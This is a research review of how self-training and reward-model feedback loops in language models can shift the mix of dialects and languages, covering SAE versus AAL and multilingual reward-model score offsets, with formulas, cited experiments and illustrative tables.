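The proof assumes that the scorer never changes and that the initial policy already produces some top-scoring responses. It also assumes that the policy can learn any mix of outputs and copies the selected data perfectly, as if it had unlimited examples. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

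To illustrate the theory, the researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as planes, cats and trucks. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 pictures, of which 2,500 were kept. In one experiment, the score was five times the probability that a separate classifier gave to "plane", and the generator's output collapsed to planes.

Another of their experiments is closer to the dialect problem. The score was the classifier's confidence in the class it rated most likely, so no class was meant to have an advantage. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix became more uneven with each round. A reward model could favour SAE in the same unintended way.

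### When people's tastes follow the model

So far the scorer's preferences have stayed fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let those preferences drift toward whatever the model produces. They cite evidence that AI writing assistants change the tone, vocabulary and even opinions of the people who use them.

In their model, a list of numbers $\varphi(y)$ describes the features of each response, such as its tone or topic, and another list, $w_t$, describes what users like. A response scores higher the better the two match. After each round, users' taste moves part of the way toward the average features of the new model's output:

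$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

The adaptation rate β is how far users' taste moves in one round. With no outside data, any single response can become the end state, depending on the starting conditions. A response with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' taste takes over completely, which Wei and colleagues call "winner lock-in".

For dialects, this would mean that people come to prefer SAE from chatbots partly because chatbots write it. Finch and colleagues suspected something similar when AAL speakers rated SAE chatbots higher. A reward model could pick up such a change only if developers kept updating it with new human comparisons instead of freezing it after training. Meta collected new comparisons every week for Llama 2.

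Wei and colleagues' experiments show lock-in clearly, but they started from an extreme preference. In the main experiment, users cared only about planes, and a picture of a plane scored five points above anything else. Planes rose from about 10% of an image generator's output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users cared only about cats, cats came to dominate instead.

The team repeated the test on text, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news stories in four categories. In each round, GPT-2 wrote 5,000 texts and trained on 2,500 of them. Sports stories made up more than 90% of its output by the tenth round when users initially preferred sports, and science and technology stories came to dominate when users initially preferred those.

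Changes in users' taste contributed little to these results. In the main image experiment, taste barely moved because β was only 0.01. Raising β to 0.3 slowed the takeover at first, because users adapted to output that was still varied and their preference for planes weakened.

A further test counts against the claim that small preferences grow into dominance. When the researchers cut the gap between planes and other pictures from five points to one, the classes stayed close to balanced for all 20 rounds, which they attribute to nearly uniform selection. But by the many-candidates formula, a one-point gap should have taken planes from 10% to over 90% in about five rounds, and the five-point gap in one.

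The formula therefore greatly overstated the speed of the shift, probably because retraining moved the generator only part of the way toward the selected pictures. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't reproduce their training mix exactly. Even when they trained GPT-2 on an equal mix of real news, its output was uneven. The dialect illustration uses a gap of half a point, so it is better read as an upper estimate of the speed than as a forecast.

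### How outside data holds the loop in place

Developers can mix reference data into each round, meaning text from outside the loop, usually by human writers. If a fraction η of the training data is the policy's own selected output and the rest is reference data, the update becomes:

$$p_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y) + \eta\,p_t(y)\,H_t(y)$$

The first term sets a minimum dialect share. In the illustration, half of the data is reference text, 30% of which is dialect, so the dialect share cannot fall below 15%. It settles near 25% with two candidates and near 22% with very many. If only a tenth of the data were reference text, it would settle near 10% and 7%, respectively.

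Reference data protects a dialect only if it contains the dialect. If half of a round's data were reference text with none of the dialect, the dialect's share would fall from 30% to 12% in one step, faster than under selection alone. The preference datasets that Mire and colleagues checked contained almost no AAL, so adding similar human text could speed its decline. Collecting text that does contain the dialect also costs money.

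Ferbach and colleagues proved that in the mixed loop, the average of $e^{r}$ still rises above its level in the reference data, so the scorer's preference continues to have an effect. They also proved that the policy stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference data, but only for loops where the policy's own output makes up less than 1/K of each round's data, which is less than half with two candidates and less than a quarter with four. The illustration with half reference data falls just outside this limit and still settles, so the condition is stricter than it needs to be. In their image experiment, mixing one part selected output with two parts real pictures kept the classes roughly even while the average score rose and then levelled off.

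Wei and colleagues proved that, with enough reference data, the loop has a single end state that both the model and users' taste reach from any starting point. Their condition is even stricter. For their weaker setting, which left the classes balanced, it would allow the model's own output to make up only about 0.3% of the training data.

Their experiments needed much less reference data than that to avoid a takeover. When half of the data was real pictures, planes, the favoured class, still grew from 10% of the output to around 50% before levelling off. The classes stayed close to even when 90% of the data was real.

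Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, reached a related bound for loops in which model outputs join a growing pool of human data without any reward model. Suppose that each round adds $m$ human examples and $k$ model-made ones, and that a newly trained model distorts some statistic of its training data, such as the share of one label, by at most δ. Then the total drift never exceeds:

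$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If four-fifths of the new examples come from the model and δ is 2 percentage points, the drift stays under 10 points however long the loop runs.

The size of δ depends on how the model produces its outputs. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos of health workers in which nothing distinguishes doctors from nurses. Two-thirds of the photos are labeled "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely label calls everyone a nurse. If its labels make up half the data, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that draws labels at random in the same proportions as the original data keeps the share at 67%.

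The same thing happened in their experiments with real photos. In activities where 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which models produced four-fifths of the labels, the figure was 97%.

They also trained GPT-2 repeatedly on its own sentence completions and counted stray quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text. With beam search, which searches for the most probable wording, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per text. With random sampling from the more likely words, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Similarly, a policy that writes in a dialect 30% of the time could stop using it if developers always trained it on its most probable response, whatever the reward model preferred.

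In another loop without a reward filter, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, found that fresh outside data slowed the decline in diversity but did not stop it.

### When poorly served users leave

A variety can also lose ground because its speakers stop using the product. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described this before chatbots were common. In their model, the number of users from group $k$ in the next round is the number who stay plus the number who join:

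$$n_k^{(t+1)} = n_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the group's average error, $\nu$ is the fraction of users who keep using the system at that level of error, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. If the system serves a group badly, more of its members leave. The next version then trains on less of their data and serves them worse.

One group can come to dominate even if no one prefers it at the start. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly less data, the system adapted to the other, and after 500 rounds the group with less data had almost none.

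Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on dialects, using a simple autocomplete system for tweets in AAL and SAE. They trained versions on data with 10% to 90% AAL tweets, then had 1,000 crowdworkers type tweets in one of the two dialects and say whether they would keep using the system. They used the answers to simulate many rounds of users staying or leaving. Under ordinary training, the median retention rate for AAL was 0.7. A training method that gives extra weight to examples the system handles poorly raised it to 0.85, with only a slight loss for SAE.

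This is direct evidence that dialect affects how satisfied people are with a language system. It is weaker evidence that AAL speakers leave, because the rounds were simulated and the crowdworkers copied tweets the researchers assigned them, regardless of their own dialect.

Developers might not notice such a loss. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) explains that overall accuracy can improve while a badly served group shrinks, because the group then counts for less in the average. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) adds that equal treatment on one measure may not help if users leave for another reason. A chatbot that answers AAL questions as accurately as SAE ones could still drive away people who find its replies condescending.

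In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to current language models, using political news. They began with 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, then lowered the left-leaning share in equal steps over three generations to imitate a group of users gradually leaving. The researchers therefore assumed these departures, and no reward model selected the data in the main loop.

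In each generation, Llama 3.1 8B continued a balanced set of 1,000 articles, and a classifier measured the share of continuations that leaned right. With synthetic training data, that share rose from 56% to 71%. With real articles in the same changing proportions, it reached only 60%. Most of the shift therefore came from training on the model's own text rather than from the changing mix of topics.

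The increase was smaller, to 65%, when the team retrained the original model each time instead of continuing from the latest version. Keeping all earlier data in the training set slowed the increase but did not reverse it. The team calls continuing from the latest version the more practical and widely adopted approach, so the larger figure may be more relevant.

Wang and colleagues got a different result in mathematics, where the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems shrank over the generations, but overall accuracy also fell. Similarly, a narrowing gap between two dialects would not be reassuring if the model were getting worse at both.

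### When a model scores itself

A separate reward model can at least give low scores to outputs the policy favors. In self-rewarding reinforcement learning, the policy provides its own reward, so its mistakes can reinforce themselves. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect on reasoning problems.

A common method has the policy answer a question many times and treats the majority answer as correct. Suppose the right answer is 15, but six of ten attempts give 12, three give 15 and one gives 20. The six attempts that give 12 get the full reward and the three that give 15 get nothing, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong. The more consistently the policy gives the same wrong answer, the more of its rewards are wrong.

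Tan and colleagues measured how far the rewards were from the correct ones, how closely they matched the policy's own judgments, and whether they tended to be too high or too low. Under existing self-rewarding methods, errors built up during training and shifted toward rewarding wrong answers. In a controlled test on arithmetic, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones.

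Pooling the judgements of several models gave results 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding method and within 3.6% of training with verifiable rewards. Pooling helps most when models make different mistakes, so it would do less to correct a preference for Standard American English that all of them share.

None of this work tested dialects, and a majority vote on a final number does not score the dialect of the explanation. But other self-rewarding methods reward the policy's confidence in its own text. A policy trained on far more SAE than AAL will probably be more confident when it writes SAE, in which case such a reward would make it write SAE even more often.

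Some evidence also suggests that models favour their own writing in several languages. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found this bias in all six language models they examined. When a model repeatedly revised its text using its own feedback, the text became more fluent but the bias grew. Accurate feedback from outside reduced the bias. The models revised their answers but were not retrained on them, so the study doesn't show whether the bias spreads through a training loop.

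### Conditions for the spread

The mathematics is convincing for the loop it describes. Three features of that loop may be missing in practice.

The first is competition between varieties on the same prompt. A policy that writes 30% of its output in a dialect might use the dialect 30% of the time on every prompt, as in the illustration. It might instead answer 30% of prompts only in the dialect and the rest only in the standard variety. Best-of-K then never compares the two, and the dialect share stays at 30% whatever the score gap.

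Selection also cannot bring back a variety that the policy no longer writes, since a share of zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. If the policy hardly writes a dialect at the start, filtering has little of it left to remove. GPT-3.5 was already close to that point with AAL when Fleisig and colleagues tested it.

For a small preference to become dominant, the loop also has to be nearly closed, with little training data from outside the latest round. Many real loops include such data. Cohere kept some human-written responses, and Meta reused samples from earlier rounds. A KL penalty with a fixed reference model also limits the shift, however many rounds the loop runs. A preference becomes dominant most easily when developers train only on the latest selected outputs and start each round from the previous round's model.

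Finally, the gap has to favor the same variety in every round. In the two-candidate illustration, suppose a second scorer made half of the selections and favored the dialect by the same 0.5 points. The two preferences would cancel exactly, and the dialect would stay at 30%.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analysed a similar conflict, in which a rival company pays people to select bad outputs. When the two groups' scores are negatively correlated, the average reward is no longer guaranteed to rise and may fluctuate. Adding real data does not restore the guarantee.

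Disagreement between reward models could have the same effect. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested all preferred SAE on rule-generated text, which would push a loop steadily toward SAE, but they disagreed on human-written pairs. A developer who switched reward models between rounds could therefore push the policy toward SAE in one round and away from it in the next.

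## The case that reward models have no steady preference for dominant varieties

Repeated selection turns a small preference into dominance only if the reward model favours the same variety in every round. Two studies from 2026 suggest that it may not. In one, reward models scored the same content higher in Greek or Hindi than in English. In the other, they favoured Standard American English (SAE) on some reasoning problems and African American Language (AAL) on others. The models were far from neutral, but they did not reliably favour the variety with the most prestige or training data.

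### The same content in 23 languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight evaluators score prompts and responses from RewardBench and its translated version, M-RewardBench, in English and 22 other languages. Four were reward models. The other four were prompted judges, general language models instructed in each language to rate a response from 1 to 5. Each evaluator scored about 100 items per language in each of four categories: chat, hard chat, reasoning and safety.

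The reward models use different scales, so the researchers standardised the scores within each model before averaging them. Greek had the highest average at 0.54, followed by Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi, and English had the lowest at −0.54. The prompted judges gave Hindi the highest average, 3.71 out of 5, and Italian the lowest, 3.20. English was close to the bottom at 3.25. Language had a statistically significant effect on the scores of all eight evaluators.

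The order roughly follows how much text each language has online. Zhou and colleagues estimated the amount of text from each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. For the reward models, the rank correlation between web share and score was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The correlation was weaker for the prompted judges. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern on hard chat and safety, with correlations between −0.58 and −0.73.

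English does not score lowest everywhere, however. Its low average comes mainly from the hard chat and safety categories, and one reward model, Skywork-Gemma, scored English highest of all 23 languages on reasoning. The reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese company's language model, scored Chinese lowest in three of the four categories, which is odd if reward models favour the language they were mostly trained on. Zhang and colleagues had found that another Qwen-based reward model was most consistent with Chinese prompts, but a model's scores in a language can be consistent without being high.

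"Lower-resource" is also relative here. The researchers classify Hindi, Arabic and Persian as high-resource and none of the 23 languages as low-resource, so the results provide little evidence about languages such as Yoruba or Swahili.

### Why pairwise accuracy misses the shift

A language offset is how much a reward model's scores shift when both the prompt and the response are translated into another language. Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it scores the better of two responses higher. This check cannot detect an offset, because an amount added to both scores doesn't change which one is higher.

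In the invented example below, a reward model scores every Ukrainian text three points above its English original.

| Response | English score | Ukrainian score |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, better response | 3 | 6 |
| Question 1, worse response | 1 | 4 |
| Question 2, better response | 1 | 4 |
| Question 2, worse response | −2 | 1 |

In both languages, the better response wins both comparisons, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. But a global threshold of 2.5 keeps one of the four English responses and three of the four Ukrainian ones, including one that lost its comparison.

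Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in real scores. For each reward model and category, they set a single cut-off at the median score and measured the share of responses in each language that passed it. The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates averaged 43 percentage points in hard chat, 37 in safety, 34 in ordinary chat and 20 in reasoning. Even among languages with pairwise accuracy above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points.

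The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B had a pairwise accuracy of 93% on English safety questions and 87% on Ukrainian ones. It accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the better response challenges the premise and the worse one agrees with it. The model ranked them correctly in both languages, but the worse response scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off for acceptance, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

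Some offsets between languages are expected, because the Bradley-Terry rule sets no common zero for different prompts. The rule doesn't explain why the offsets of several reward models would follow the same order, but they do so only loosely. The reward models mostly gave their highest and lowest scores to the same languages, but some pairs of models had almost uncorrelated scores across the full set.

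Pairwise accuracy was not uniformly high either. One reward model, URM-LLaMA, ranked only 56% of Hebrew chat pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. An offset alone can't explain this, because shifting all Hebrew scores equally would leave the ranking within each pair unchanged.

### Does uncertainty explain the high scores?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that uncertainty leads reward models to give higher scores in languages with less training data, even though language models generally perform worse in those languages. A reward model may have learned a less exact standard for good writing in an unfamiliar language and therefore score text in that language more leniently.

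They estimated uncertainty from the underlying language model's surprise at each response. If the response consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) $t_1,\dots,t_T$ and the prompt is $x$, the total surprise is

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log P(t_j \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is higher when text is harder for the model to predict. Averaged over the reward models, languages with higher total NLL tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was weaker within individual reward models, between 0.35 and 0.67, and the weakest was not statistically significant. On reasoning questions, Skywork-Gemma had a correlation of −0.66, so it tended to give languages with higher NLL lower scores.

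Total surprise is a doubtful measure of uncertainty because it also grows with the number of tokens. For URM-LLaMA, total surprise averaged 9,441 for Hebrew responses and 3,603 for English ones, but the averages per token were almost the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the Hebrew text being split into more tokens. Zhou and colleagues defend the total, arguing that an unfamiliar language is both more surprising and split into more tokens, so dividing by the number of tokens hides the effect.

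A per-token figure near 34 suggests a fault in the calculation for Llama 3. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly among them would give an average of about 12, which is far better.

The researchers also tried measures that don't use token probabilities. For two prompted judges, they sampled five written judgements of each response and measured how much these differed in meaning. Languages with more disagreement got higher scores, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. This is better evidence for the uncertainty explanation. A similar result for URM-LLaMA is less convincing. It relies on disagreement among five parts of the model as a measure of uncertainty, but each part predicts a different attribute of the response, so the parts could differ for that reason alone.

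Uncertainty leaves a good deal unexplained even if we accept the measure. Zhou and colleagues split each score into four parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{content} + \beta\,\text{NLL} + b(\text{language}) + \text{noise}$$

Even with NLL in the equation, the language term $b$ improved the prediction in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and category, so surprise did not account for the whole effect. The improvement ranged from 1% to 19% of the variation in scores and was largest for Skywork-LLaMA on hard chat.

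A further test of whether surprise raises scores compared more and less surprising responses within the same language. The more surprising responses usually scored higher on reasoning and safety questions, but three of the four reward models tended to score them lower in ordinary and hard chat. URM-LLaMA scored them lower in all 23 languages on hard chat and higher in all 23 on safety. These results also count against a simple preference for text with more tokens, which would shift scores in the same direction in every category.

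### Poor answers and machine translation

The result may also depend on which responses were analyzed. Zhou and colleagues analyzed scores only for the rejected response in each pair, because these scores varied more. A reward model that often misses mistakes in Hindi would score bad Hindi answers higher than bad English ones. It might also score good Hindi answers lower than good English ones, because it would miss their strengths too. An average over bad answers alone cannot distinguish these errors from a general tendency to score Hindi higher.

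Two findings fit the poor-judgement explanation. Scores were most spread out in English and least spread out in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, as expected if the reward models distinguished less sharply between answers in those three languages. Gureja and colleagues had also already found that reward models are less accurate in languages with less data. Scoring the better responses as well would show whether the explanation is right.

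The translations may also affect the comparison. Zhou and colleagues describe the non-English text as professional human translation, but Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate and then had people check and filter the results. English is therefore the only language in the comparison with no machine-translated text. A translation system can also improve the wording of a clumsy answer, in which case the translated version would deserve a higher score than the original.

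Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, found that GPT-4o tended to choose machine-translated text over human-written text in the same language, even when the translation had flaws. Across the 30 languages they tested, the tendency was strongest where training data was scarce. This could explain both the low score for English and some of the ranking of the other languages. A benchmark with original writing in every language would avoid the problem, but its contents would match less closely across languages.

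### When judges compare two languages directly

Zhou and colleagues scored one response at a time. Studies in which a judge chooses between two languages have given conflicting results.

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, showed four language models a good English answer alongside its Chinese translation and let them call a tie. The models called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. When they did choose, all four picked Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the strongest preference, choosing Chinese 15% of the time and English under 3%. A language model wrote the Chinese translations, so a preference for machine translation could again be part of the reason.

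Yin also translated whole comparisons, putting the question and both answers into Chinese or a mixture of Chinese and English, and between 10.7% and 14.4% of the judgements changed. All four judges matched the correct labels most often in English, so they were better at judging English without preferring it.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about preference in *Fairness or Fluency?*. They had seven judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, one in English and one in another language. Most favoured the English answer whether or not it was correct, especially when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured the language of the question.

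The two designs differ enough to explain some of the conflict. Yin's judges could call a tie between equally good answers, but the second study's judges had to pick one, even if they could not tell which was correct. The second study also used professional translations and included Yoruba and Swahili. In its main example, judges tended to prefer the less surprising answer, with a correlation of roughly −0.3 to −0.4 between surprise and preference. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found the opposite link. Differences in surprise did not fully explain the bias against Yoruba answers, so the judges also seem to penalize the language itself to some extent.

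The literature on single responses is no more settled. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to languages with less data. One of these, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages. Agreement between a model's judgements in different languages averaged only about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither a larger model nor multilingual training directly improved agreement.

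There is good evidence that language affects scores, but poor evidence for any general rule about which languages benefit. The claims that judges always favour English or always favour smaller languages both look wrong.

### Reasoning problems in SAE and AAL

For dialects, the main evidence on this side comes from *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), which tested ten open reward models on about 1,200 reasoning problems that exist in both SAE and AAL. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the SAE problem and once after the AAL version. Yang subtracted the second score from the first, so a positive gap favours SAE.

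Eight of the ten reward models had an average gap that differed significantly from zero, but they did not lean the same way. Five favoured SAE and three favoured AAL. The direction also changed with the type of problem when Yang pooled the ten models:

| Type of problem | Average score gap | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | SAE |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | Neither clearly |
| Logic | −0.08 | AAL |
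| Planning | −0.14 | AAL |

None of these gaps had an effect size above 0.25. At that size, the favoured version scores higher in about 60 of 100 pairs. Mire and colleagues had found effects of up to 1.03 when they rewrote prompts and responses together.

Pooled averages understate the gaps for some reward models. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen, Yang's test statistic implies an effect of about 0.42 in favour of SAE, which means the model would score the SAE version higher in about 66 of 100 pairs. Developers may use a single reward model for a whole training stage, so this figure can matter more to them than an average over ten. The pooled averages also combine reward models with very different scales, so the models with the widest range of scores affect the result most.

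Yang also reports a reversal within one model family. The research institute Ai2 has released one reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only to predict text, and another built on the version that Meta then trained to follow instructions. The first favoured SAE by 0.41 points, and the second favoured AAL by 0.19. Yang concludes that pretraining does not fix the preference. However, this is only one pair, and Ai2's 70-billion-parameter reward model, also built on an instruction-trained Llama, favoured SAE very slightly.

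Yang tested whether reward models dislike certain dialect words. The test used tokens that appeared only in the AAL texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and tokens that appeared only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Ten reward models scored each token as an answer to the question about "the greatest thing ever" that Christian and colleagues had used. Nine of the ten gave the AAL-only tokens higher scores on average, with a mean effect size of 0.24.

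This makes a blanket penalty on AAL vocabulary unlikely, but it is weak evidence of a preference for AAL. "Calculate" is a poor answer to the question in any dialect, and words from textbook problems may score low because they are dull. The test does show that a reward model's scores for single words can favor a different dialect than its scores for whole texts.

The AAL problems also indirectly test the uncertainty explanation. AAL was harder to predict than SAE for all nine base language models that Yang tested. If surprise generally raised scores, most reward models should have favoured the AAL versions, but only three clearly did. The comparison is imperfect because Yang varied the problem, while Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured surprise at the response.

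That difference in design also limits how far Yang's results contradict those of Mire and colleagues, who compared SAE and AAL replies to the same prompt. A reward model's scores could barely change with the dialect of the question and still be lower for answers written in AAL. Reasoning problems are also unlikely to reveal a strong dialect preference, because correctness matters most in the response.

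Language models show a much steadier bias when asked about tone or the speaker. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated AAL texts as less professional in tone than matching SAE texts, and their writers as less educated. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that SAE more often got high ratings for positive traits when the models were given explicit dialect cues. These ratings were of people and style, not of how well a response answers a prompt, but a reward model that has learned to favor a professional tone could bring the same bias into its scores, probably more for a cover letter than for a logic puzzle.

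### What a loop would do with these preferences

If this view is right, self-training should not erode every minority variety in the same way. Some languages might even gain training data, though that data would be unsuitable.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 poor safety responses in English and 1,000 in Ukrainian, and a developer filters them with a global threshold at Skywork-LLaMA-8B's acceptance rates. About 230 of the English responses and 670 of the Ukrainian ones would enter the training data. The next policy would train on more Ukrainian than before, and more of it would be bad. This would look like progress for Ukrainian speakers if the developer only counted responses in each language, but their model would be less safe. Best-of-K selection within each language would avoid this particular problem.

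Zhou, Resck and colleagues also suggest that a policy could learn to switch languages to earn a higher reward. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they always translated the prompt along with the response. A Hindi response to an English prompt might well score badly.

If reward models have no steady preference for dominant varieties, dialect drift should depend on the task and the reward model. A reward model might push a policy toward SAE in coding help and slightly toward AAL in planning advice, and switching reward models between rounds could reverse either push.

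But disagreement among ten reward models doesn't mean that any one of them is unsteady. A developer who keeps the same scorer and mix of tasks applies the same preference in every round, so the mathematics of repeated filtering still holds. The lack of a common preference therefore suggests that loops will still drift, but in different directions. The claim of no steady preference is much stronger for the field as a whole than for a single training run.

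All of this is inference, because neither study followed a policy through training. Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored existing text, and Yang writes, "We conduct no model training". Yang also ran most experiments only once and used parallel texts that cover a narrow range of situations. The prediction about Ukrainian is based on measured acceptance rates and assumes only a global threshold. The predictions about AAL are more speculative, since Yang never changed the dialect of the answer.

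A reward model with no steady preference would also do little to correct gaps that already exist in the policy. Yang found such gaps in nine base models, before any reward model was involved. The same problem written in SAE and in AAL would adjust a model's parameters in quite different ways, with an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated SAE texts. What a model learns from an SAE text may therefore transfer poorly to the same content in AAL, and a policy could fall behind in AAL even if its reward model had no preference between the two.

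## The case that unequal ability matters more than the scorer's taste

A self-training loop can drop a language even if the scorer ignores language. Suppose a policy solves more maths problems when it writes in English than in Ukrainian. English responses then earn rewards more often, so training makes English more likely, even though the reward depends only on the answer. On this view, whether a language survives the loop depends mainly on how well the policy performs in it.

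Experiments with verifiable rewards show that this kind of loss happens, at least in small models. Other researchers have used the same gap in ability to improve the weaker language, so unequal ability doesn't have to lead to loss. The outcome depends largely on whether the loop lets an English response compete with one in the user's language.

### Losing Ukrainian under a reward for correct answers

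Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, translated GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They trained three small models on the translations with GRPO. A response received a reward if its final answer was correct, whatever language the response was written in.

The most striking result came from training Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on the Ukrainian problems. Its accuracy on Ukrainian test problems rose from 54% to 71%, while Ukrainian fell to 0.3% of the words in its reasoning and English rose to 97%. (The starting share of Ukrainian is unclear, because one table in the paper implies 83% and another 98%.) Most of the switch to English happened between training steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also jumped.

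The researchers tracked the switch with a word ratio:

$$\text{word ratio} = \frac{\text{words in the target language's script}}{\text{all words counted}}$$

To compute it, they remove mathematical notation and symbols, split the remaining text into words and classify each word by its alphabet. In the Ukrainian run, Cyrillic words count as Ukrainian and Latin ones as English. This works well for a switch between two alphabets, but it would miss a switch from Ukrainian to Russian and could not distinguish African American Language (AAL) from Standard American English (SAE).

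### How the switch builds up

GRPO compares each response's reward with the average reward for the same prompt. Suppose a hypothetical policy answers Ukrainian problems in English 20% of the time, and that 80% of its English responses and 50% of its Ukrainian ones are correct, for 56% overall. In a large group of responses, the average advantage is then about +0.48 for an English response and −0.12 for a Ukrainian one. Correct responses receive the same reward in either language, so this gap arises because a smaller share of the Ukrainian responses are correct.

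The effect over several rounds is easier to calculate for a simpler loop, in which developers keep every correct response and the next policy copies the mix. If $a_E$ and $a_U$ are the accuracies in English and Ukrainian, the odds of English against Ukrainian change by a fixed factor each round:

$$\text{odds}_{t+1} = \text{odds}_t \times \frac{a_E}{a_U}$$

This has the same form as the formula for repeated filtering by a reward model. The factor here is 1.6, the same as a score gap of 0.47 points would produce with very many candidates.

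| After each round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in English | 20% | 29% | 39% | 51% | 62% | 72% |
| Overall accuracy | 56% | 59% | 62% | 65% | 69% | 72% |

Accuracy rises by 16 points in this example only because the policy uses its stronger language more often. It has not become better at maths in either language.

Park and colleagues found signs of the same thing in a real model. They took a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which was built mostly on English text, and trained it on the Chinese problems. Before training, it solved 36% of the test problems only when they were in English, and 46% in both languages. Afterwards, it solved 10% only in English and 80% in both. By then it responded to Chinese problems almost entirely in English, so the most likely explanation is that it had learned to apply its English reasoning to Chinese questions.

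That helps a Chinese speaker who only wants the right number, but hurts one who wants to follow the working.

### Why harder problems trigger it

After Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on GSM8K alone for 2,000 steps, 94% of the words in its responses to Korean test problems were still Korean. When it trained for the same number of steps with about 7,000 harder problems added, the share fell to 14.5%. On a separate test of more difficult maths, the share fell to 2%, while accuracy rose from 27% to 47%.

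Park and colleagues suggest that harder problems widen the gap between a model's English and its Korean reasoning. Even with a constant gap, harder problems would shift the language mix faster, because the formula depends on the ratio of the two accuracies. Suppose the gap stays at 30 points, but the policy gets only 40% right in English and 10% in the other language. The factor is then 4, and English goes from 20% of responses to 50% in one round and 80% in two. On easy problems, with accuracies of 95% and 90%, the mix would hardly change.

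Difficulty alone doesn't cause the switch. When the team fine-tuned the same Qwen model on worked Korean solutions to the same problems, about 97% of its words were still Korean. That training gave the model no chance to earn a reward for using English. It scored 31% on the harder test, 16 points below the model that had switched.

### The runs that kept their language

Seven of the 15 runs on GSM8K alone lost the target language, and the other eight kept it. The table shows the target language's share of words on GSM8K test problems after training.

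| Training language | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% | 94% | 93% |
| Japanese | 2% | 96% | 96% |
| Korean | 14% | 82% | 94% |
| Thai | 1% | 84% | 8% |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99% |

OLMo 2 switched to English every time. Llama and Qwen kept Chinese and Japanese, for which they probably had more training text, and Park and colleagues conclude that a language with less data is more likely to collapse. But Llama lost Ukrainian and kept Thai, while Qwen did the reverse. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences either, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 lost both Korean and Chinese, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B kept both above 90%.

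Qwen's Ukrainian run is hard to explain if ability decides everything. Before training, the model solved 74% of the problems in English and only 35% in Ukrainian, so it could have gained a lot by switching to English. But it stayed in Ukrainian and gained only 5 points.

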